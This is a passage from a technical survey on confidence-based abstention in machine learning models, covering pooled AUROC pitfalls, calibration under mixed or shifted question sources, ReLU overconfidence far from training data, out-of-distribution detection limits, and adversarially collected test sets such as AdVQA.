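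Abstaining on low confidence can make accuracy worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence when an answer is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Their confidence scale starts at zero, where the model considers two answers equally likely. Raising the threshold removes the answers with margins closest to zero. Whether accuracy on the remaining answers rises or falls depends on whether the margins have a longer tail on the right-answer side or the wrong-answer side.

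Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If its centre is at +1, 84% of the answers are right, and keeping only those with confidence of at least 1 raises accuracy to 96%. If the centre is at −1, 16% are right, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 4%. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric distributions with a suitable shape, base accuracy alone determines whether abstaining helps or harms.

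Real margins needn't be symmetric, so low accuracy doesn't always make abstention harmful, as Qwen's results on tweets show. But Jones and colleagues did find that abstention caused harm in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, which they grouped by hair colour and gender. As the system abstained more, overall accuracy rose, but accuracy fell in the group whose hair colour the model got wrong most often. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, abstaining on half of the questions overall raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. An average over all questions can therefore hide a group in which abstaining on low-confidence answers helps less or even lowers accuracy.

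### One score, two meanings

Confidence can also rank answers perfectly within each source and badly when the sources come together. This invented example has ten familiar questions and ten unfamiliar ones:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions | 8 with confidence 0.60 | 2 with confidence 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar questions | 4 with confidence 0.90 | 6 with confidence 0.80 |

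Confidence has an AUROC of 1 within each source. With a threshold of 0.55, the model answers only the eight familiar questions it gets right, but it also answers all ten unfamiliar questions and gets six wrong, a risk of 60%. With a threshold of 0.85, it would answer only the four unfamiliar questions it gets right, but none of the familiar ones.

Pairing each of the mixture's 12 right answers with each of its 8 wrong ones gives 96 pairs. All eight familiar right answers have lower confidence than all six unfamiliar wrong ones, which accounts for 48 pairs. In the other 48, the right answer has higher confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. With separate thresholds for familiar and unfamiliar questions, the system could answer 12 of the 20 questions without a mistake, compared with only four under a single threshold.

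Kallus and Zhou give the general formula. If $d$ and $e$ stand for sources,

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_{d}\sum_{e} P(d\mid\text{right})\,P(e\mid\text{wrong})\,\text{AUROC}_{d,e},$$

where $\text{AUROC}_{d,e}$ is the chance that a right answer from source $d$ has higher confidence than a wrong one from source $e$. Testing each source separately measures only the terms where $d$ and $e$ are the same. In the example, two-thirds of the right answers are familiar and three-quarters of the wrong ones are unfamiliar, so half of all the pairs belong to the one comparison that goes wrong.

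The example is extreme because models usually have lower confidence on unfamiliar questions, not higher. What matters is whether confidence falls far enough.

### Reading comprehension with mixed questions

Kamath and colleagues tested this with a BERT model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages whose answers are always quoted from the passage. They took unfamiliar questions from five other datasets in the same format, including questions about news articles, trivia questions and questions that require combining several facts. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of the other datasets. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right and, on average, 39% of the others.

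The model's average confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but still too high for its accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its SQuAD answers were right, compared with about 45% of its answers to the unfamiliar questions. Part of this gap arises because SQuAD's training data has one accepted answer per question and its test data has several, which makes the model look underconfident on SQuAD. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer, the model was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on the unfamiliar questions.

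Kamath and colleagues also report how the questions answered at 80% overall accuracy divided between the two sources. From this we can estimate the pass rates in the Bayes calculation:

| At the threshold for 80% overall accuracy | SQuAD | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 81% | 39% |
| Right answers that pass | 68% | 55% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 24% | 25% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 92% | 58% |

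Wrong answers passed the confidence threshold about equally often in both sources, but the unfamiliar questions produced more than three times as many wrong answers. If the pass rates had been the same as on SQuAD, lower base accuracy alone would have reduced accuracy among answered questions from 92% to about 65%, which is most of the drop to 58%. A given score therefore means a lower chance of being right largely because the model makes many more mistakes while its confidence barely falls.

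As in the mixtures of VQAv2 and AdVQA, mistakes on unfamiliar questions force the threshold up, so the system withholds reliable answers to familiar ones. A system needs some hint about which questions are unfamiliar to be stricter with only those.

Kamath and colleagues' calibrator gets such hints from its inputs. It is a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, that predicts whether BERT's answer is right. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, different from the one that supplied the unfamiliar half of the test, and used another 800 questions for tuning. They averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose the two non-SQuAD datasets, one for training and one for testing.

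| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detector that abstains on foreign-looking questions | 37.9% |
| Top-answer confidence | 48.2% |
| Top-answer confidence, with 2,000 outside questions added to BERT's training | 51.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% |

The extra coverage came almost entirely from familiar questions. In the same breakdown, the calibrator raised the share of SQuAD questions answered from about 59% to 76%, while the share of other questions answered stayed near 36%. Passage length was an important clue because it differs a lot between the datasets. Without it, coverage fell to 51.7%, erasing more than half of the calibrator's advantage. The model's probabilities were still essential, as coverage was only 24.6% without any of them.

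The calibrator's advantage over top-answer confidence was largest when the test mixed questions from SQuAD and an unfamiliar dataset. It nearly vanished when all the questions came from either source alone. This is the best evidence that the calibrator mostly corrects comparisons between sources. Kamath and colleagues also take it as a sign that top-answer confidence performs well on questions from a single source, but the two methods could perform similarly because both rank the unfamiliar questions poorly. BERT's name-finding results on news show that confidence can lose most of its ranking power even within one unfamiliar source.

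The calibrator helped more when its outside training questions resembled the unfamiliar test questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA both use text from web pages, and training the calibrator on either one helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA's questions about several facts at once. Strict grading also inflated the number of confident mistakes. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the TriviaQA answers that were marked wrong despite the calibrator's high confidence, and found that 62% were valid alternatives or slightly different stretches of text, compared with 34% on HotpotQA.

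### Mixtures can also flatter a score

Mixing sources can also raise the AUROC. Suppose a score in the invented example gave every familiar question 0.9 and every unfamiliar one 0.6. It couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either source, but its AUROC on the mixture would be 0.71, because the familiar questions are easier. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns against pooled AUROC for this reason. In simulated data from *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023), combining two datasets inflated the AUROC when the dataset with more cancers had higher scores, and deflated it when that dataset had lower scores.

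Someone who applies one threshold to all questions needs the pooled result, since the system will compare questions from different sources. The AUROC for unfamiliar questions alone shows whether a model can recognise its own mistakes on them.

Pooling different kinds of question can change which confidence score looks best. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) compared 35 scores on about 11,000 answers by one language model to four kinds of question. On held-out answers, one score beat the other on all four kinds in 239 of the 595 pairs. In 66 of those 239 pairs, the score that lost on every kind did better on some mixture of the four.

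All 66 reversals disappeared when Movahhedrad and colleagues replaced each score with its rank among answers to the same kind of question. Ranking this way requires knowing what kind each question is, and it discards useful information when one kind really is harder. The number of reversals is also uncertain, because many depended on how strictly the answers were graded. Reversals were rarer in a similar test of four confidence scores on photographs with four families of damage. In 15 of the 18 comparisons between two scores, the same score won in every family, and that score never lost on a mixture.

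### Moving a threshold

A shift can occur even when the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues chose a confidence threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge that gave 7.3% risk at 87% coverage. They then changed the prompt to ask for explicit reasoning steps. With the old threshold, coverage fell to 67% and risk rose to 20.3%. Choosing a new threshold brought risk down to 6.7%, but at only 36% coverage. They attribute this to the higher uncertainty of answers written with reasoning. That would explain the fall in coverage, but not why the answers that still passed were wrong so much more often. Answers with the same score must have become less likely to be right.

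An old threshold can also be too strict. When Salem and colleagues applied a threshold from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions with up to ten options, to ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of the questions, compared with about 70% using a threshold chosen on ARC Challenge itself. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered none with the MMLU-Pro threshold. This avoids wrong answers but makes the two models useless on questions that Qwen gets right 87% of the time.

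Some thresholds do carry over. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports a test on long factual texts in which thresholds chosen on one collection of prompts, LongFact, were applied to another, FactScore. The trade-off between risk and coverage was worse on FactScore, but risk stayed fairly close to the intended levels, especially the lower ones.

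## Why a network can be confident about inputs it has not learned

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has only learned to tell cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an aeroplane. Softmax has to divide a total probability of 1 between "cat" and "dog", so one of them gets at least 0.5. If the aeroplane shares some feature that separated dogs from cats in the training pictures, "dog" may get 0.99. That number only reflects how much better "dog" fits than "cat", so it can be high even when neither label fits.

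The difference seldom matters on familiar questions, because the right answer is nearly always among the known answers. On an unfamiliar question, the right answer may not be among them, or the clues that used to point to it may now point to a different answer.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) illustrates both with a network that reads handwritten digits. A stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous, and more training examples wouldn't settle it, because some people who write that shape mean 1 and others mean 7. A picture of a shirt isn't ambiguous, but the network has never learned what to do with one.

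Cross-entropy training teaches a network to be less confident where its training data is ambiguous. If that data contains no shirts, training does not teach the network to lower its confidence on an image of a shirt, because the loss is computed only on training examples.

To separate the two kinds, imagine many networks that fit the training data about equally well but differ elsewhere. Let $p_\theta$ be the probabilities from the network with weights $\theta$, and let $H$ be entropy. The entropy of the networks' average prediction then splits into two parts:

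$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big] + I(Y;\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual networks, which measures ambiguity. The second is the mutual information between the answer $Y$ and the weights, which measures how much the networks disagree. Here is an invented example with two networks and two yes-or-no questions, with entropy in bits:

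| | "Yes" from network 1 | "Yes" from network 2 | Average | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar question | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The average prediction is 0.50 for both questions, so even someone with both networks couldn't tell the questions apart from the average alone. Most users have even less information because they have only one network. On the unfamiliar question, they would see either 99% confidence in "yes" from network 1 or 99% confidence in "no" from network 2, with no sign that the other network disagrees.

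Low confidence could mean either kind of uncertainty, but this does little harm for abstention because both are reasons not to answer. High confidence is the problem, because it may be no evidence that the network knows anything about an unfamiliar question, even though it is good evidence that a familiar one is unambiguous.

### Scaling an input until confidence reaches 1

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that high confidence on strange inputs is unavoidable for one common type of network. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the network's confidence towards 1.

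The networks in question are built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0,t)$: they pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so a whole network of them is piecewise linear. The space of possible inputs divides into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within region $r$ the logits are

$$f(x) = V^r x + a^r.$$

Each row of the matrix $V^r$ contains the slopes for one answer, and $a^r$ is a list of constants.

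The theorem assumes that $V^r$ doesn't have two identical rows in any region. Then for almost any input $x$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a scale $\alpha>0$ and an answer $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

and the confidence tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

In the proof, the scaled input $\alpha x$ moves away from zero in a straight line as $\alpha$ grows. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one. From then on, the logit of answer $k$ is $\alpha\langle v_k,x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of that region's matrix. The gap between the logit of the answer with the largest $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ and every other logit then grows linearly without limit, so that answer's softmax probability approaches 1.

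"Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two answers tie for the largest slope. Identical rows could produce such a tie throughout a region, so the theorem requires that no two rows be identical. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network.

A network with a single input is enough to see the effect. Suppose it tells cherries from plums by their weight $x$, in tens of grams, and the logit for "plum" minus the logit for "cherry" is

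$$g(x) = 2\max(0,x) - \max(0,x-4) - 5.$$

With two answers, the probability of "plum" is $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$.

| Fruit | Weight | $g(x)$ | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 10 g | −3 | cherry | 0.953 |
| Large cherry or small plum | 25 g | 0 | tie | 0.500 |
| Plum | 40 g | 3 | plum | 0.953 |
| Large plum | 60 g | 5 | plum | 0.993 |
| Melon | 1 kg | 99 | plum | almost exactly 1 |

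The network handles the ambiguous 25-gram fruit correctly. But above 40 grams the gap between the logits grows by 1 for every 10 grams, however heavy the fruit, so the network is much more confident that the melon is a plum than that a real plum is a plum. Temperature scaling doesn't help. Dividing the logits by 10 lowers the confidence for the 40-gram plum to 0.57, but still leaves a gap of 9.9 for the melon, which gives a confidence of 0.99995.

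Softmax alone does not cause this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also studied radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and confidence falls to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of answers. Such a network would give the melon a confidence of about 0.5.

The theorem also doesn't apply to some modern networks. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Most language models use it or something similar. Their confidence therefore can't get arbitrarily close to 1 as the input grows, but it can still be very high, because a gap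 of 10 between two logits gives a confidence of 0.99995.

### What the theorem leaves open

Real inputs can't grow without limit. A pixel has a maximum brightness, and a question can't be multiplied by a number. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, so they tested how much scaling was needed in practice. For images of random noise, they searched for the smallest scaling factor that made a network 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

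Most of these scaled images were too bright to be valid. When the researchers clipped them to the valid range, each of the four networks still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. However, the researchers had chosen the scaling factors to produce high confidence, and clipping makes the images unusual. At a factor of 8.1, for example, it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the image is mostly white.

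Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on meaningless images whose pixel values were within the valid range. They started from noise and searched for changes that raised the network's confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The resulting images had no visible structure, but average confidence on them was 1.000 for all four networks, compared with 0.46 to 0.83 on similar noise without the search. These tests don't establish that a user would often meet such images by accident.

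### Confidence usually does fall

The same networks were less confident on ordinary unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The digit network's average confidence was 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.49 on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.95 on its own test photographs and between 0.74 and 0.80 on four other image sets.

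Hendrycks and Gimpel had already tested whether this drop is large enough to detect foreign inputs. The AUROC in the table below is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen foreign one, so it doesn't depend on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Trained on | Foreign inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on foreign inputs |
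|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 0.85 | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 65% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
| Newspaper text | Blogs | 0.61 | 93% |

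Across all of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.99 for images and 0.61 to 0.95 for text. It was lowest for blogs, which they say are unusually close to the newspaper text the model had learned from.

The digit network was 91% confident on average about pure noise, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so ranking inputs by confidence still separated the two well.

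Pearce and colleagues collected results from other studies and found that top-answer confidence distinguished foreign inputs from familiar ones with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.99. Methods designed to recognise foreign inputs typically added only 0.01 to 0.05. If networks simply became more confident as inputs got further from their training data, top-answer confidence should do far worse than this.

### Why foreign inputs often get weak, mixed signals

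Pearce and colleagues explain the success by looking at a classifier's last layer. Earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers called features, which we can picture as an arrow $z$. Each answer has its own arrow of weights, $w_i$, and its logit is

$$w_i\cdot z = \|w_i\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two arrows. The logit is high when the features are strong and point in the same direction as that answer's weights.

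Cross-entropy training tends to spread these weights out evenly. Pearce and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the loss is lowest when each class forms a tight cluster and the classes are as far apart as possible. With three classes, the weights point 120 degrees apart. This leaves a large region of low confidence between the clusters, so unfamiliar inputs that land there can be detected. The weights in trained networks came fairly close to this arrangement, though those of related classes, such as dog breeds, were closer together.

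To test whether the arrangement of the last layer's weights matters, they froze those weights in various positions and trained the rest of a small network on three kinds of digit. They also trained a version whose last layer could learn. All the versions classified about 99.5% of test digits correctly, but only the one with evenly spread weights and the one with a trained last layer were good at identifying pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

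Evenly spaced clusters wouldn't help if unfamiliar inputs landed inside or far beyond them. Pearce and colleagues argue that deep networks filter for the features that separate the training classes. A picture of a shirt contains few of the strokes and loops that distinguish digits, and rarely in the usual combinations, so its features are weaker than a digit's or point in a direction between the known classes.

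They tested the idea by shrinking digits to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels, training a network on them, and then giving it $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy, but all partly resembled the digit the network predicted.

With idealised spacing and some further simplification, both effects fit into one formula for the confidence:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\exp\left[-s\left(\frac{1}{K-1}+c\right)\right]}.$$

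Here $s=\|z\|$ is the strength of the features, and $c$ is their familiarity, the largest cosine between $z$ and any answer's weights. For ten classes, it gives:

| Strength $s$ | Familiarity $c$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 |

In this example, an unfamiliar combination of strong features barely lowers the confidence, weak features lower it more, and both together lower it a lot. The formula is also consistent with the theorem about scaling, since making an input enormous increases $s$ but barely changes $c$, which pushes confidence towards 1. Pearce and colleagues think pictures like the melon example mislead people because a single weight leaves no features to filter, and because scaling is the most obvious way to produce an outlier. Real unfamiliar photographs, however, are usually no brighter than familiar ones.

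*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) describes a similar pattern more generally. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move towards a constant close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. This fits the filtering account, because once the features have faded, the prediction depends mostly on the network's built-in biases.

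For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the best guess that ignores the input gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. With ten equally common classes, confidence on unfamiliar inputs would drift towards 0.1, which is ideal for abstention. But if "yes" were right for 95% of the training questions, confidence would drift towards 0.95, and a threshold of 0.9 would let through answers that didn't depend on the question. Falling back on this guess is therefore safe only if no answer dominates the training data.

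Filtering can also hide unfamiliar content. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images with unfamiliar marks, such as ink on photographs of skin. Most methods were worse at detecting marks whose colour differed from that of the part of the image the network relied on. For a classifier of reddish skin lesions, one method that compares internal features with those of the training images had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

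This makes sense if the network responds only to features that help it classify lesions. Replacing a digit with a shirt removes the digit's features, but adding black ink beside a lesion leaves the lesion's features in place. Anthony and colleagues found a smaller effect for methods based on the network's output, such as top-answer confidence, than for those based on its internal features. The effect also matters less for abstention if the ink doesn't change the network's answer.

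### Extrapolation or overlap?

Pearce and colleagues then estimated why confidence still misses foreign inputs. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on each of five datasets in turn and used the other four as foreign inputs. Three things could go wrong:

- Extrapolation: a foreign input lands beyond the training clusters, where confidence is even higher, as with the melon.
- Conflation: the training data contain ambiguous examples with low confidence, so a foreign input has to score lower still to stand out.
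- Overlap: a foreign input gets nearly the same features as a familiar one.

A score that measures how common an input's features were in training avoids extrapolation and conflation, because it doesn't depend on the boundaries between answers, but it can't avoid overlap. Pearce and colleagues therefore fitted a density model to the features and compared its AUROC with that of the entropy of the softmax probabilities. On average, entropy scored 88.4% and the density model 92.6%. The researchers attributed the 4.2-point difference to extrapolation and conflation together, and the 7.4 points between the density model and a perfect score to overlap. If top-answer confidence, which scored 87.7%, were used instead of entropy, the difference would be 4.9 points.

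| Trained on | Lost to extrapolation and conflation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Pictures of clothing | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.0 | 17.5 |

(The paper prints 0.7 as the overlap for CIFAR-10, but its other figures imply 10.7.)

Overlap was the larger problem on the three datasets of colour photographs, and extrapolation and conflation were larger on the two simpler ones, so the average depends a lot on which datasets are included. The estimate for overlap is whatever the density model failed to detect, so a better model might have lowered it. Still, the loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 is hard to explain by extrapolation, which gets most of the attention in discussions of overconfidence.

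If extrapolation is the problem, a better formula applied to the same features could solve it. But if a shirt and a digit produce the same features, no formula that uses only those features can tell them apart, and the network itself has to learn more. In a second test, networks first trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, showed almost no overlap. However, the foreign images in that test were easy to recognise as foreign, such as satellite pictures given to a network that classified pets.

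### Label uncertainty is not unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues think the approach is mistaken, even when it does well on such tests. Top-answer confidence measures label uncertainty, meaning doubt about which known answer to give. Detecting foreign inputs requires estimating the probability that an input came from a different source than the training data. Label uncertainty is often high when this probability is high, but ordinary training does not guarantee it.

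A small network trained on CIFAR-10's cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for the dogs were almost indistinguishable from those for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

Confidence can also be misleadingly low on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label applies and the network rightly has low confidence in any one of them. When Li and colleagues tested how well confidence-based scores separated only these photographs from unfamiliar images, the AUROC was only around 0.6.

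They also tested 14 image models on three sets of foreign images, with the threshold set low enough to accept 95% of familiar ones. On average, 66.5% of the foreign images also passed. A useless score would have let through 95%, so confidence helped, but not enough to reject most of them. The largest model, trained on an internet-scale collection of images, did better than average but still accepted 45% to 56% of the foreign images, depending on the set.

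To support their case, Li and colleagues argue that some error is irreducible. Confidence is computed from the features in the last layer, so familiar and foreign inputs with the same features must get the same confidence, and the same value for any other score computed from those features. To estimate how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, including foreign examples that a real detector would never have. They treat one minus its AUROC as the error that no method can remove without changing the network. On a difficult set of foreign images, this error was still more than 5% for the largest model.

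The logic is sound when the features are identical, but the estimate is less certain because a more flexible classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. The true limit could therefore be lower. Overlap also doesn't seem to be the only obstacle, since the best practical method in the same experiments did worse than the linear classifier for every model.

Measuring the disagreement between plausible networks doesn't fully solve the problem either. With more training data, fewer sets of weights fit well, so the networks disagree less. Li and colleagues point out that the disagreement would vanish with unlimited familiar data, even though foreign inputs would still exist. In a small test with images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, adding familiar data made a method based on this disagreement worse at detecting foreign images.

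For abstention, the criticism is only partly relevant. If a photograph of several objects gets low confidence, the answer may well be marked wrong, so abstaining is reasonable. One language test used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same setting, 95.6% of the sentence pairs from another dataset passed, but that dataset was for the same task and had the same three possible answers, so accepting them could be correct. Accepting the dogs is a failure for both purposes, because every accepted answer is wrong.

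### Taking frames out of a video

The input itself may also contain too little information for the network to answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tests this by keeping the questions the same and removing most of the video. The experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash and 300 multiple-choice questions from NExT-QA, a dataset of short clips. The questions were split equally among causes, the order of events and simple descriptions.

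With the full set of 15 to 18 frames per clip, the model's stated confidence worked well for abstention. Abstaining when confidence was below 0.71 reduced the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, and the system still answered 63.7% of the questions.

When the frames were then reduced to six, the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9. Removing 67% of the frames changed average confidence by less than 6%, and the paper concludes that the model doesn't detect when it lacks evidence.

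That comparison uses the wrong standard, because confidence should match the chance of being right, not the number of frames. If stated confidence had fallen by two-thirds, it would have averaged about 0.27, well below the 72.6% of answers the model still got right. Neighbouring frames often show much the same thing, and the paper acknowledges that fewer frames don't mean proportionally less useful information.

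It also reports a harder test that uses six frames from only the first or second half of each clip. The token-based columns below use the top letter's probability, taken from separate requests for a single-letter answer. Because the prompts differed, only the changes within each pair of columns are comparable.

| Frames shown | Accuracy, stated-confidence prompt | Average stated confidence | Accuracy, single-letter prompt | Average token-based confidence |
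|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18, whole clip | 76.4% | 0.818 | 82.4% | 0.871 |
| 6, whole clip | 72.6% | 0.786 | 81.3% | 0.876 |
| 6, first half | 74.3% | 0.792 | 77.3% | 0.861 |
| 6, second half | 74.7% | 0.800 | 78.7% | 0.872 |

Stated confidence fell by roughly as much as accuracy in all three tests. With six frames from the whole clip, for example, accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and confidence by 3.2. At the threshold of 0.71, the error rate was almost unchanged at 9.3%, while coverage fell to 53.7%. A useful signal should behave this way when questions become slightly harder.

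The paper's example of overconfidence is a question about how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. When the model had all the frames, it answered correctly and stated a confidence of 1.00, but when it had six, it answered wrongly and stated 0.70. That is too high for a wrong answer, but it is a large drop, and a threshold of 0.71 would have made the system abstain.

The case against token-based confidence is stronger, and it rests on the tests in which the model saw only half of each clip. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points in one test and 3.7 in the other, but confidence fell by one point in the first and not at all in the second. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to nearly 9. The test with six frames spread over the whole clip adds little, because confidence rose by half a point and accuracy fell by about one, a difference of only three or four questions out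 of 300. It seems that the top letter's probability did not reflect most of the information lost when the clips were halved, though results from 300 questions and one model are suggestive, not conclusive.

On descriptive questions, stated confidence may also have missed some of the effect of removing frames. At a threshold of 0.71, the system answered fewer questions about causes and the order of events after the frames were removed, and its accuracy on those it still answered rose. It answered 81 out of 100 descriptive questions both before and after the removal, but its mistakes on them rose from six to eleven.

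## Adversarial questions and confident errors

People find adversarial questions by searching for ones that a model gets wrong. That search alone makes high confidence on these questions less trustworthy, even if they look familiar.

### How people collected AdVQA

For AdVQA, Sheng and colleagues had crowd workers try to fool a single model, MoViE+MCAN, which had won the 2020 competition on the ordinary VQA questions. Workers could move on once they found a mistake or tried ten questions, and they could skip a photograph after three failed attempts. Two other people judged each claimed mistake, and a third broke ties.

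The workers asked 75,669 questions and claimed that the model had got 33,074 of them wrong. Checking confirmed 28,522 of these errors, or 38% of all the questions. Finding one took about five tries and four minutes on average.

| Accuracy | Ordinary VQA questions | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 91% |
| The MoViE+MCAN model that workers questioned | 74% | 10% |
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again from a different random start | 71% | 27% |
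| Ten other models trained on ordinary VQA questions | 58% to 74% | 25% to 34% |

The model being questioned scores 10% instead of zero because of questions on which the ten reference answers differ. When all ten agree, it answers only about 0.1% of the questions correctly.

Always giving the most common answer for each type of question, such as "no" or "2", would score 27%, about the same as most of the models. Many of the models were weak at counting, and 42% of the questions in AdVQA's test set ask for a number, compared with 12% in the ordinary set. Many were also weak at reading. The best model, which scored 34%, could read text in pictures.

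Images can also be adversarial in the sense that someone has optimised tiny changes to their pixels to fool a model. Such images are very unlikely to arise by accident, but anyone might ask an adversarial question, such as what brand a television is. Training a model to resist these pixel changes doesn't seem to help with adversarial questions. VILLA, which had this training, scored 25% to 26% on AdVQA, and UNITER, a similar model without it, scored 25% to 27%.

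### What the filter does to confidence

Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions, and we keep only those it gets wrong. A second model matches the first model's confidence on every question and its accuracy at each confidence level, but it repeats only some of the first model's mistakes.

| Confidence | Questions | Right, either model | Kept by the filter | Kept questions the first model gets right | Kept questions the second model gets right |
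|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 570 (95%) | 30 | 0 | 18 (60%) |
| 0.70 | 300 | 210 (70%) | 90 | 0 | 45 (50%) |
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 (40%) | 60 | 0 | 15 (25%) |
| All | 1,000 | 820 (82%) | 180 | 0 | 78 (43%) |

The filter removes the first model's 570 confident right answers and leaves its 30 confident mistakes, so accuracy at a confidence of 0.95 falls from 95% to zero, although the model itself has not changed. Abstaining below a confidence of 0.8 would still avoid 150 of the model's 180 mistakes.

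The second model's accuracy at 0.95 confidence falls to 60% because it repeats 12 of the first model's 30 confident mistakes. If the two models' mistakes were independent, it would repeat only one or two of them, and its confident answers would still be about 95% right. Its accuracy at high confidence on the filtered set therefore depends on how many mistakes it shares with the first model, even though it is well calibrated on the original questions. Its confidence also ranks right answers above wrong ones less reliably, with AUROC falling from 0.79 on all 1,000 questions to 0.64 on the filtered 180.

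### How much of the failure is built in?

One objection to adversarial test sets is that models do badly on them because the sets were designed to make them fail. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with an automatic filter that trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal features and removes the test examples that most of them get right. They built the filter from each of 18 models in turn. With one of the strongest, no model scored above 45% on the remaining MultiNLI examples. Most had scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and guessing gives about 33%.

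The filter lowered scores much more for models built on the same base as the filtering model than for others, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. It also kept a disproportionate number of examples whose labels people disagreed about. Some apparent confident errors on a filtered set may therefore reflect disagreement about the right answer.

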